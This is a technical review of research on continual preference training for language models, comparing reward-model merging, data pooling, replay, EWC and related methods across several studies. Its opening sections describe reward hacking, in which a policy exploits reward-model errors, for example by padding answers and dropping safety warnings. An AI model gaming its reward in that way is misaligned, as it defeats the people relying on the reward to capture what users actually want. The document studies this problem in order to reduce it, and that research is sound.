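In the most direct test so far, averaging the weights of reward models from successive rounds worked no better than keeping only the newest one, and neither matched a single reward model trained on all the preference pairs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF, using a large model in place of human labellers. The standard for judging responses stayed the same throughout, while the policy's responses changed from round to round.

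### Why the reward model needs new data

A reward model only approximates what people prefer, and a policy trained against it can learn to exploit its errors, which is called reward hacking or overoptimization. Suppose annotators tended to prefer longer answers about ibuprofen because the longer ones mentioned the risk of bleeding. The reward model might learn to reward length itself, and the policy would then learn to write long answers without the warning. *CharacterFlywheel* reports an example from production, in which the reward model's win rate on user conversations passed 70 percent for version 12 of Meta's chat model while real users' engagement got worse. Meta afterwards tried to keep the win rate below 65 percent.

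New pairs help to correct this. If the policy has begun to pad its answers, padded answers appear in the next round's pairs and annotators can mark them down. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the standard loop, which then trains the next reward model on all the pairs collected so far. Merging would avoid retraining on this growing dataset, since each reward model would need training only on its own round's pairs.

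### Four simulated rounds

Wolf and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions for simulating preference training. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters acted as the labeller. It is known as the gold model because its scores count as the truth within the experiment. Each round had four steps:

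1. The policy wrote responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better response in each pair.
2. The experimenters trained a small reward model on the pairs.
3. They trained the policy for 6,000 steps to raise the small reward model's scores, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Every 300 steps, the gold model scored the policy's responses to 2,000 instructions kept out of training.

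If the small reward model's scores rise while the gold scores fall, the policy is exploiting its errors. To check this by hand, people would have to judge about 40,000 responses per round for every run, and Wolf and colleagues ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

They plotted the gold score against the policy's distance from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

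With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At a distance of 1 nat, a typical response from the trained policy is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely under that policy as under the starting one. At 50 nats, the factor is $e^{50}$, or about 5 × 10²¹. The distance adds up over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response, so the change per token is much smaller. In a response of 256 tokens, the maximum length, each token is on average about 1.2 times as likely at 50 nats and about 2.2 times as likely at 200 nats.

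### Pooling all the pairs worked best

Wolf and colleagues first compared three training sets for the reward model: the latest round's pairs alone, a sample drawn equally from every round so far, and all the pairs together. They restarted the policy from the same initial model each time.

By round four, all three options were far better than the first round's reward model, which led the policy to negative gold scores beyond about 200 nats. Pooling all the pairs gave the highest gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and the sample did slightly better than the latest pairs alone. The order was the same in round two.

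By round four, however, the pooled reward model had trained on four times as many pairs as the one that used only the latest round, and Wolf and colleagues point out that larger datasets are already known to reduce overoptimization. One version of the sample helps separate the effect of quantity from that of variety, because it included each instruction exactly once and was therefore the size of a single round. Its small advantage over the latest pairs suggests that older responses are somewhat useful in themselves, but that most of the benefit of pooling came from having more data. The experiment therefore does not show that 3,000 old pairs are better than 3,000 additional new ones would have been, though this matters little to a developer who has already paid for the old pairs.

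The sample is also only a rough test of replay, which normally adds old pairs to a full batch of new ones. Here the old pairs replaced some of the new ones, and by round four, three quarters of the new pairs had gone unused.

Even pooling did not eliminate reward hacking. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed over the rounds but levelled off after about three. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two models' scores, because a reward model can be right on average but wrong about the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again once the policy was far from its starting point.

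### Merging did not replace the missing data

In the second comparison, each reward model trained on its own round's pairs, and Wolf and colleagues combined the finished models. They tried three main options:

- use the latest reward model and discard the others
- run all the reward models and average their scores (an ensemble)
- average their weights to make one model

Up to about 50 nats, all of these performed about equally well. Beyond that, neither the ensemble nor the averaged model had a significant advantage over the latest reward model, and pooling remained the best choice. The ensemble and the averaged model differed noticeably from each other only at middle distances. An ensemble has to run every reward model on every response, so weight averaging gave roughly the same result with fewer resources, and discarding the old models required even fewer.

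Ensembles did better with larger reward models. At 160 million parameters, the ensemble came close to pooling by round four. Worst-case optimization, a more cautious kind of ensemble that trains the policy on the lowest of the models' scores, also came close. Wolf and colleagues describe no result for weight averaging at this size. Weight averaging may improve too, because averaging the weights of two similar models gives nearly the same scores as averaging their outputs. But this holds only while the weights are close, and training on different rounds could push them further apart.

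A large ensemble needs less memory and computation if its members share most of the network. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one reward model three separate output layers and used the lowest of the three scores. With 1.3 billion parameters, this model worked about as well as three separate reward models and needed less memory and time. The design is awkward for successive rounds, though, because training the shared part on new pairs also changes the inputs to the old output layers. Keeping one LoRA adapter from each round avoids this problem if the shared model stays frozen. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers.

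A more basic weakness of ensembles is that their members can make the same mistake. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) reported that a cautious ensemble with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization without reducing performance, but its labels were simulated. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human labels and found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. If every round's annotators favoured long answers, all the reward models may reward length, and combining them will not correct that bias.

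### Why weight averaging looked better in WARM

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) had reported much more favourable results for weight-averaged reward models. They trained several reward models on the same pairs of summaries, labelled by a larger language model. The runs used different data orders, learning rates and dropout settings, and some started from different checkpoints of the same earlier training run. They then averaged the models' weights into one reward model and used it to train the policy.

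A policy trained for 3,500 steps with an average of six reward models won 79.4 percent of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. The labelling model judged the comparisons. Averaging also delayed reward hacking. Using ten models instead of six delayed it further but did not raise the best score.

These gains were large even though averaging hardly changed the reward model's accuracy. When Ramé and colleagues averaged two reward models in various proportions, accuracy on unfamiliar summaries stayed between about 75.8 and 76.5 percent. A rare error barely changes accuracy on such a test, but it can matter a great deal once training rewards the policy for triggering it.

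WARM and the later simulation are consistent because they averaged different kinds of models. WARM's models had all trained on the full preference dataset. They differed mainly through accidents of training, which averaging tends to cancel out. Ramé and colleagues showed this by reversing a quarter of the training labels. The averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did, and it was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, each model had trained on only one round of data, so the others could not make up for everything it had missed.

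The two studies also used different baselines. Ramé and colleagues compared their averaged model with a single reward model trained on the same data, so they didn't test it against a model trained on more. In sequential preference training, the closest equivalent of WARM would be to train several reward models on all the pairs collected so far and average their weights. That might well improve on full retraining, but it would also take several times as much compute.

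WARM's theory gives another reason for caution about averaging across rounds. Ramé and colleagues analyse a simplified two-layer model in which the first layer detects features of a response and the second decides how much each feature counts. Suppose that only one of four reward models has learned a particular feature. An ensemble averages the models' scores, so the feature keeps a quarter of its effect on the score. Averaging the weights reduces both the feature's detector and its second-layer weight to a quarter, so the feature keeps only a sixteenth of its effect.

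| Reward models that learned the feature | Weight in an ensemble | Weight after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 of 4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

This is useful if the rare feature is noise, as in the experiment with reversed labels, but harmful if it is an earlier norm that only one round taught, such as refusing a particular kind of request. Real networks are more complicated. In the simulation, every round followed the same standard, so all the reward models probably learned most of the useful features. This would fit the small difference between ensembles and weight averaging in that simulation.

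Ramé and colleagues suggested that their method "could seamlessly support iterative and evolving preferences", because weight averaging had reduced forgetting in other settings, but they did not test this. The simulation covers only iterative preferences and gives little support for that part of the claim. Whether the method can support evolving preferences is still an open question.

### Restarting the policy

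In their third comparison, Wolf and colleagues started each round's policy from the initial model, the previous round's policy, or an interpolation between the two. Merging policies trained on different preferences is a separate question.

Restarting from the initial model was the most reliable choice, and combining it with pooled data gave the best results overall. Policies that continued from the previous round did not recover from earlier overoptimization. After they overoptimized in round two, their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Restarted policies improved every round with the same sampling of old pairs. Wolf and colleagues attribute part of the continued policies' failure to the long training, which had narrowed the range of their responses and left them less to learn from.

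Interpolation gave results between those of the other methods. The average score improved over the rounds, more so with larger reward models, but the runs with the worst overoptimization did not recover. If training has harmed the policy, moving it halfway back toward its starting point keeps some of that harm.

In RLHF, a developer who restarts the policy can use the reward model to retrain it on what it had learned before. This depends heavily on the reward model retaining earlier norms, which is a good reason to train it on all the preference pairs. With DPO, the developer has to retrain the policy on the stored pairs themselves. Restarting also limits how far the policy can improve, because every round has to repeat earlier learning.

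### What a constant labeller leaves out

The gold model's preferences stayed the same throughout, so labels from round one were still just as valid in round four, which favours pooling. If the developer had reversed a rule between rounds, the pooled data would have contained contradictory labels, and adding more old pairs could have made the reward model worse.

The constant labeller also favoured using only the latest pairs. All four rounds drew on similar instructions and the same standard, so a reward model trained only on the fourth round missed few norms. In a real product, the latest round might contain nothing about refusals or medical advice, and the newest reward model could then be much worse than a merged one on those subjects. The tie between the two in the simulation is therefore weak evidence about forgetting. Wolf and colleagues also judged their methods mainly by the policy's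 gold score, but calculating backward transfer would require accuracy on each earlier round's pairs.

*CharacterFlywheel* reports results from human annotators and much larger reward models, with 70 billion parameters. Its data included live chats, in which annotators compared two replies after each turn. On these pairs, the December 2024 reward model, trained on all the data up to then, scored 64.4, 63.1 and 64.8 percent on the September, October and November batches. The models trained when those batches were new had scored 60.8, 64.4 and 62.8 percent, so backward transfer was +1.4 points. This was less than the +2.0 points on finished conversations, but pooling still improved average accuracy on earlier batches of the harder live-chat data.

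The same results suggest a problem for merging. The September reward model scored between 50.0 and 51.3 percent on the three later batches of live chats, about the same as guessing. If it were merged with a newer model, a large share of the weights would come from a model that is almost no help on current conversations. Merging could still help preserve what the model learned from September's annotators, but Meta did not test a merged model or one trained only on the latest batch.

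*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also found that it was better to keep older pairs. It updated a reward model with older pairs labelled by the original reward model, newer pairs based on comparisons between policies, or both. Using both led to the best policy, while using only the newer pairs made the reward model slightly worse. The labels came from models here too, so this is further evidence about changing responses, not changing norms.

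Pooling has its own weakness when the policy writes the responses for every round, because the policy then influences the data that will train its future reward models. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show mathematically that the usual training method ignores this influence, and argue that the feedback loop can lead to a failure they call alignment collapse. Keeping every old pair does not remove the feedback loop, because earlier versions of the policy wrote those responses too.

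## How well do replay and regularization keep preferences learned earlier in a sequence?

When a policy was trained on six preference datasets in a row, replay preserved earlier preferences better than EWC but did much worse than training on all six together. Replay with an added merge-like step matched joint training. Most of the evidence comes from papers that introduce a new method and use replay or EWC as a baseline, so their authors had more reason to tune the new method than the baseline.

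### Six datasets in a row

Li and colleagues, whose *LifeAlign* appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, on these datasets in order:

1. Capybara-Preferences (following instructions)
2. HC3 (answering questions as well as human experts do)
3. the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a collection of preference pairs from Anthropic
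4. the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF
5. Safe-RLHF (safe answers)
6. TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions)

On each dataset, the model went through three passes of supervised training and then three of DPO. The table gives the average of three scores for its answers, in percent. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measure word overlap with a reference answer, and the third score is a grade from 1 to 10 given by a larger language model, DeepSeek-V3.

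| Method | Backward transfer | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | −13.36 | 22.34 |
| EWC | −8.75 | 26.09 |
| Replay | −4.46 | 32.22 |
| LifeAlign | 0.91 | 37.67 |
| Joint training on all six | – | 38.00 |

Replay reduced forgetting by two thirds, and EWC reduced it by about one third. This is consistent with *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which describes replay as the most direct remedy for forgetting.

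Two of the final scores do not match the results that Li and colleagues report for the separate datasets, which imply 23.9 for the unprotected model and 37.5 for joint training. With these scores, the order of the first four methods stays the same, but LifeAlign and joint training are effectively tied.

The forgetting is more severe than in Bhandari and colleagues' two-stage DPO experiments, although the scores are not comparable. The supervised stage may be part of the reason, because its learning rate was 20 times that of DPO. Much of the forgetting could have happened before DPO introduced rejected responses.

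Two other baselines did poorly. Learning to Prompt, which freezes the model and trains only small added prompts, had the best backward transfer of all (+1.85), but it learned so little that its final score was 18.81, lower than with no protection. Gradient Episodic Memory, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own method, stores old examples as replay does, but uses them only to block updates that would raise the loss on those examples. Its backward transfer was −11.90, hardly better than with no protection. If the old and new gradients were nearly at right angles, as Bhandari and colleagues found in their runs, the method would rarely have blocked an update.

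### Where EWC did better than replay

The averages hide large differences between datasets. These are the judge's scores at the end of the sequence:

| Method | Capybara | HC3 | Harmless | Helpful | Safe-RLHF | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 34.7 | 37.7 | 50.2 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 66.9 |
| EWC | 48.0 | 22.8 | 61.8 | 47.7 | 41.6 | 55.1 |
| Replay | 49.8 | 53.2 | 47.9 | 31.8 | 47.0 | 64.9 |
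| LifeAlign | 50.6 | 54.8 | 54.4 | 46.5 | 64.7 | 73.4 |
| Joint training | 52.9 | 56.4 | 50.2 | 54.0 | 60.1 | 68.6 |

EWC had the highest harmlessness score of any method, while replay scored slightly worse on both halves of HH-RLHF than training without protection. Replay's overall advantage came mostly from the first two datasets, including HC3, where EWC did very badly. A developer who cared mainly about harmlessness would rank EWC above replay.

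However, a model trained on the harmlessness pairs alone scored only 45.8 on them, lower than every method in the table. A high score on these pairs therefore doesn't necessarily show that a method preserved what the model learned from them, since it may partly reflect behavior learned from other datasets or already present in the original model.

Word overlap is even less reliable for refusals. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and "No, that would put people in danger" both refuse a request but share almost no words. On the harmlessness data, joint training had a BLEU score of 5.3 and LifeAlign 21.0, although their judge scores differed by only four points. Two of the three scores in the main average measure overlap, so the judge scores deserve more weight.

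Li and colleagues call EWC overly conservative, meaning that it protects old learning so strongly that it hinders new learning. The judge's scores support this only for the last dataset, where EWC trailed the unprotected model by 12 points. For the first five datasets, the average score just after learning each one, calculated from the final scores and the backward transfer, was 56.2 for EWC and 52.6 for replay. The model trained with EWC therefore learned these datasets well enough, but then lost more of what it had learned than the model trained with replay.

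They also ran EWC at only one penalty strength, 0.1. Van de Ven found that the best strength varies widely, so a tuned penalty might have done better.

### How LifeAlign combines replay with a merge

LifeAlign keeps a buffer of old pairs and adds two things to it. One is a modified DPO loss. If $p$ is the policy's implied chance of preferring the winning response, DPO's loss is $-\log p$ and LifeAlign's is

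$$-(1-p)^2 \log p$$

The extra factor shrinks as the policy becomes more confident. The gradient is 60 percent as strong as DPO's when the policy is undecided about a pair, and 3 percent as strong when it is 90 percent confident. An old pair that the policy still gets right therefore has little effect on training, but its effect grows again if later data make the policy unsure. This works because Li and colleagues always compare the policy with the original, unadapted model. If they reset the reference each round, training would treat pairs the policy had already learned as new.

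The other addition filters the weight change after each round. Li and colleagues train LoRA adapters, and process each adapter's change as follows:

1. Break the change into components and keep the strongest, enough to make up 90 percent of its total squared size.
2. Split the result into a part that lies along the directions of earlier rounds' changes and a part at right angles to them.
3. Halve the part that overlaps with earlier rounds and keep the rest in full.
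4. Add the result to the old weights.

For example, suppose an earlier round changed two weights by $(3, 0)$ and the new round changes them by $(-2, 1)$. The overlapping part is $(-2, 0)$. The filter removes half of it, which leaves a change of $(-1, 1)$, so the first weight moves back only half as far and the second changes in full.

The filter is equivalent to merging the old and new models with a coefficient of 0.5 in directions that earlier rounds used and 1 in all others. It halves changes in the used directions even when they agree with earlier ones, although Li and colleagues describe this overlap as conflict. For example, if earlier rounds used only the first direction, a new change of $(2, 1)$ would become $(1, 1)$.

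They tested the two additions separately, with these results from the judge:

| Loss | Weight change | Backward transfer | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Unfiltered | −7.02 | 49.11 |
| Modified | Unfiltered | −4.47 | 51.83 |
| DPO | Filtered | −0.01 | 55.63 |
| Modified | Filtered | 1.31 | 57.42 |

The filter alone almost eliminated forgetting and helped more than the modified loss. Li and colleagues do not say whether they kept the replay buffer in every row, but the top row's results strongly suggest that they did. Its final score is identical to that of plain replay, and its backward transfer is close to replay's −6.66. If so, the test shows that adding a merge-like step to replay helps a lot, but it does not show how the step would perform without stored data.

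It is also unclear whether the filter needs to be so elaborate. By the sixth dataset there are only five earlier changes to compare with, so step 3 can act on at most five directions in each adapter matrix. Li and colleagues did not test a simple average of the old and new models, which would show whether choosing the directions matters.

### Replay came closer on other models

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These are again averages of the three scores:

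| Starting model | Replay: backward transfer | Replay: final | LifeAlign: backward transfer | LifeAlign: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −4.46 | 32.22 | 0.91 | 37.67 |
| Mistral | −2.35 | 38.71 | −0.36 | 40.10 |
| Llama | −0.64 | 38.06 | 1.86 | 39.91 |

LifeAlign's lead in the final score shrinks from 5.5 points on Qwen to 1.4 on Mistral and 1.9 on Llama. On Mistral, the judge scored plain replay as high as LifeAlign or slightly higher on three of the six datasets. The filter's large benefit on Qwen may therefore be partly due to replay working unusually badly there. The tables give no error ranges, so some of these differences could be chance. Li and colleagues give no results for EWC or joint training on Mistral and Llama, so it is unclear whether replay also beats EWC on those models or how close it comes to full retraining.

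### COPR: replay with a fixed target

Replaying a stored preference pair with ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap between the two responses' likelihoods, because the loss keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025) found in *COPR* that a policy trained on three datasets with DPO and replay wrote unusually repetitive text. In its output, 42 percent of adjacent word pairs were distinct, compared with 69 percent in human text.

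Their method, continual optimal policy regularization (COPR), gives the policy a fixed target instead. For each response to a prompt, it computes a target share of the probability:

$$P^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{A(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{A(y')/\beta}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy from the previous round, the sum covers only the responses recorded for that prompt, and $A$ is a bounded reward. For a preference pair, the winner gets a reward between 0 and 1 and the loser gets the negative of that number. Suppose the old policy found the careful and curt ibuprofen answers equally likely. With rewards of 0.5 for the careful answer and −0.5 for the curt one, and $\beta = 1$, the target shares are 73 and 27 percent. Training lowers the squared difference between the logarithms of the actual and target shares, so it stops raising the careful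 answer's share once that share reaches 73 percent.

In later rounds, COPR keeps the policy close to the old targets on stored pairs. The weight on this constraint rises automatically when the policy drifts past a set limit and falls when it is within that limit. This is similar to logit distillation, but it requires storing only a few numbers per pair.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-7B to answer questions from HH-RLHF, then to summarize Reddit posts, then to complete film reviews in a positive tone. A separate automatic scorer graded each task from 0 to 1. The replay methods stored 5 percent of the old data, about 2,500 examples by the third dataset.

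| Method | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training in sequence | 0.720 | −0.043 |
| Supervised training with EWC | 0.736 | −0.013 |
| Supervised training with DER++ | 0.743 | −0.018 |
| Supervised training on all data | 0.749 | – |
| DPO with replay | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| RLHF on all data | 0.786 | – |

COPR scored very close to full retraining with RLHF, whose scores varied by 0.04 to 0.07 between runs on each dataset. DPO with replay was 0.028 behind retraining. When Zhang and colleagues replaced only COPR's constraint with ordinary replay, its average score dropped to 0.752, slightly below DPO with replay. COPR's advantage therefore came from the fixed targets on old pairs, not from a better way of learning new pairs.

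The experiment gives less evidence about EWC because Zhang and colleagues combined it only with supervised training, which teaches the model to imitate the preferred responses and ignores the rejected ones. Within that group, EWC led to slightly less forgetting than DER++, the version of logit distillation that also replays labels. DER++ ended with an average 0.007 higher, but that difference is about the size of the variation between runs. The gap between EWC and replay is much smaller here than in the six-dataset sequence, and the two experiments together do not settle how far EWC trails replay on preference pairs.

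### CPPO and training without old data

An earlier method, continual proximal policy optimization (CPPO), is for developers who no longer have the old data. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) therefore included no replay baseline in *CPPO*. They split a collection of Reddit summaries in two and trained first on posts about relationships, then on all other subjects.

Their reward model gives one of the cleaner results on regularization. After the first round of training, it ranked 74.4 percent of the relationship pairs correctly. This fell to 69.7 percent after ordinary training on the other subjects, but only to 72.0 percent when that training used memory aware synapses, a relative of EWC. The penalty roughly halved the forgetting on a test set of some 45,000 comparisons, while accuracy on the new subjects was almost the same with it (74.8 percent) as without it (75.0 percent).

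For the policy, a small GPT-2 model, CPPO modifies PPO by giving every generated summary two weights, one for learning and one for staying close to the old policy:

- If a summary is likely and scores well, both weights rise.
- If it is likely but scores badly, or unlikely but scores well, the learning weight rises and the retention weight falls.
- If it is unlikely and scores badly, both weights fall, because the example is probably noise.

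A larger reward model, trained on all the preference data, scored the final policies. Training in sequence without protection against forgetting scored 2.50, PPO with EWC scored 2.80, and CPPO scored 3.21. Full retraining scored only 2.67, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to PPO being unstable.

The methods helped less with forgetting than these figures suggest. After the first round, when there was no earlier preference dataset to forget, CPPO already scored 3.18, PPO with EWC 2.83 and plain PPO 2.63. Most of CPPO's lead came from steadier training on a single dataset. But CPPO's score on relationship posts rose by 0.16 after the second round, while the score with EWC fell by 0.04.

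CPPO did less well in later comparisons with replay. In the six-dataset sequence, its backward transfer was −8.40 and its final score 25.89, about the same as EWC. On COPR's three tasks it averaged 0.742, below DPO with replay. It did best when the type of task stayed the same. In another COPR experiment, on 18 subject areas from the Stanford Human Preferences collection, CPPO averaged 0.890, full retraining 0.879, COPR 0.877 and DPO with replay 0.858. The scores for CPPO and full retraining varied by more than 0.04 between runs, so their order means little. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two COPR experiments to CPPO's reliance on one reward model, which can adapt more easily to new subjects than to a different kind of task.

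### Order and buffer size

The order of the datasets changes how much a policy forgets. When Li and colleagues reversed their sequence, backward transfer on the judge's scores improved from −6.66 to −3.41 for replay and from −10.20 to −5.64 for CPPO, while LifeAlign's fell from 1.31 to 0.51. Part of this change arises because the averages cover different datasets. The original order leaves out TruthfulQA, and the reversed order leaves out Capybara-Preferences.

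An earlier version of the COPR paper, *COPR* (2024), tested four orders of its three tasks. The final average varied little, from 0.762 to 0.784, but forgetting, measured by backward transfer, varied more. The policy forgot most (−0.049) when it learned summaries first, then questions and answers, then film reviews. It forgot least (−0.006) when it learned film reviews first, then summaries, then questions and answers.

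That last result understates how much the policy forgot. The study also measured how far each task's score fell from its earlier best, and the average drop was 0.030. For both numbers to be right, the film-review score must have risen by about 0.05 while the policy learned to summarize, then dropped again. Backward transfer leaves out the scores in between, so the rise offset most of the later fall. A developer who releases a model after every round should therefore look at the whole table of scores.

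Increasing COPR's replay buffer from 1 to 10 percent of the old data roughly halved forgetting, with backward transfer going from −0.041 to −0.019, but raised the average score only from 0.764 to 0.784. A 2 percent buffer did slightly better than a 5 percent one. Each of the three tasks has one broad aim, which a few hundred examples can represent. A small random buffer can miss rare norms, so it may not work as well for them.

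### Merging policies from successive rounds

*TPMM-DPO* (2026) applies merging to iterative DPO, which trains a policy over several rounds. It uses learned weights to combine the policies saved at different rounds. The reasoning is that early policies keep more of the original language ability, middle ones best balance that ability with the new preferences, and late ones may have deteriorated from noisy labels and overoptimization.

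This is a different problem from forgetting an earlier dataset. An early policy may also follow an earlier norm that a later policy no longer follows, and merging could restore some of it. But that depends on which preference pairs the developer uses to learn the merge weights. If they all come from the newest round, that step doesn't reward a policy for following the older norm.

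## Is merging preference-trained models as good as training one on the pooled data?

Merging separately trained policies can work as well as training one policy on all the preference pairs, and sometimes works better. The outcome has depended on the merging method and on how carefully the developer mixed the pooled data. For reward models from successive rounds, however, training on the pooled data worked better than merging.

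Most of the evidence comes from parallel merging, which trains a separate policy on each dataset from the same starting model and then combines the policies' weights. These experiments test whether one model can satisfy several preferences without being trained on all the datasets together. They cannot measure forgetting, because no policy is trained on one dataset after another.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

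Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, ran the broadest comparison. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups by what the annotators had judged:

- helpfulness (HelpSteer and three others)
- harmlessness (UltraSafety)
- honesty (Truthy-DPO and GRATH)
- helpfulness and honesty (UltraFeedback)
- helpfulness and harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar)

They trained one DPO policy on each group, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and merged the five policies in thirteen ways. They repeated this with Mistral-7B-Instruct. For comparison, they trained policies on three mixtures of all the groups. The first had a fixed ratio, usually one honesty or harmlessness example for every ten helpfulness examples. The second was selected with a reward model, ArmoRM. The third was filtered with Hummer, a method for limiting conflict between the datasets' aims.

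The helpfulness score averages eight benchmarks, mostly mathematics, exam questions and coding. The honesty score is the share of 500 prompts that the policy answered without making things up, as judged by GPT-4. Harmlessness has two parts: the share of safe replies to harmful prompts, and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the policy answered. A high score on the second part means little over-refusal.

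| Model | Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe replies | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Starting model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3 | Fixed-ratio mixture | 59.7 | 54.7 | 92.1 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3 | Hummer mixture | 60.1 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3 | Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3 | RESM merge | 59.7 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |
| Mistral | Starting model | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
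| Mistral | Fixed-ratio mixture | 41.7 | 62.0 | 81.1 | 73.0 |
| Mistral | Hummer mixture | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Mistral | Plain average | 42.4 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| Mistral | RESM merge | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Yang and colleagues' own method, RESM, builds on an earlier one called TSVM. TSVM breaks each policy's weight change into components, keeps the strongest, and makes components from different policies orthogonal before adding them. RESM also gives each policy more influence in the layers where its weight changes were unusually large, and varies the number of components kept from layer to layer.

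Training on mixed data beat merging on several measures. On Llama-3, Hummer was more helpful than all thirteen merges, and only one merge gave as many safe replies as the mixtures. On Mistral, all three mixtures were more honest than every merge but slightly less honest than the starting model. The mixtures also had the best Llama-3 scores on MT-Bench, the only helpfulness test that grades open conversation. MT-Bench hardly affects the helpfulness average because it is scored out of 10 and the other tests are scored out of 100.

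Yang and colleagues rank the methods by their average relative improvement on the three aims. For Llama-3, they report 15.0 percent for RESM and 10.2 percent for Hummer, although Hummer's separate scores imply an average of only 8.8 percent. More than three quarters of RESM's gain came from harmlessness. That harmlessness gain came entirely from answering more harmless prompts, since RESM's share of safe replies fell. The 2.6-point gap in honesty could easily be due to chance, since the test used 500 prompts.

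RESM also answered 69 percent of the harmless prompts, more than any of the five policies it merged. Those policies answered between 22 and 59 percent, with a mean of 38, and the model made by plain averaging came close to that mean. RESM seems to have moved further in a direction that several of the policies shared. Each policy had trained for only one pass over its data, so a model trained for longer on the mixed data might have moved further too.

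Merging also had more chances to win, because thirteen merges were compared with three mixtures. Of the twelve existing merging methods, six beat Hummer's recalculated score on Llama-3 but only three beat it on Mistral, two of them by 0.05 points or less. Only TSVM had a clear lead on both models. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit et al. (2026) found that this family of methods, designed to avoid interference or to work with selected components, typically brought no notable improvement over the base model. Their models were more varied than Yang and colleagues' five policies, which shared a training recipe.

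### An earlier test in six languages

A year earlier, in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere (2024) asked the same question about safety and general quality. They trained one copy of Aya 23, an eight-billion-parameter multilingual model, on general data and another on safety data. They then merged the two and compared the result with a model trained on a mixture containing about 15 percent safety data. They did this once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO.

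GPT-4 judged the outputs in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. The table shows the percentage reduction in harmful outputs relative to Aya 23 and the percentage of general prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the new model to Aya 23.

| Method | Supervised: harm reduction | Supervised: win rate | DPO: harm reduction | DPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 70.7 |
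| Mixture | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Safety data only | 64.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Linear merge | 49.1 | 76.0 | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 58.2 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES merge | 45.2 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 |

TIES discards small weight changes and then, for each weight, keeps only the changes in the majority direction. DARE-TIES first drops some changes at random. SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line.

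With supervised training, the four merges averaged 6.0 points higher than the model trained on mixed data on win rate, but 4.6 points lower on harm reduction. With DPO, they averaged 2.8 points higher on win rate and 2.2 points higher on harm reduction. The paper's headline gains of "up to 8% and 10%" come from different models, a linear merge after supervised training and a TIES merge after DPO. The TIES merge lost 7.4 points on general quality.

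SLERP was the only method to beat the mixture on both measures in both settings. Interpolating along an arc instead of a straight line probably had little to do with this, because two models fine-tuned from the same base have weights that point in almost the same direction, so the two paths nearly coincide. Aakanksha and colleagues also let the blend ratio vary across the parts of the model in every method except linear merging, which may explain more of SLERP's lead.

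The DPO mixture was a weak baseline. The model trained only on safety pairs beat it on both measures, so a larger share of safety data might have closed much of its gap with the merged models. In English, merging did worse than the DPO mixture, which cut harmful outputs by 69 percent, compared with 33 to 60 percent for the merges.

Aakanksha and colleagues also tested the order of the steps. The results in the table come from applying DPO to each model and then merging the models with SLERP. When they merged the supervised models first and then applied DPO, harm reduction rose to 61.2 percent and the win rate fell to 74.0. This shows that a merged model can be given further preference training, although they did not test it on several preference datasets in turn.

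### A stronger way to pool

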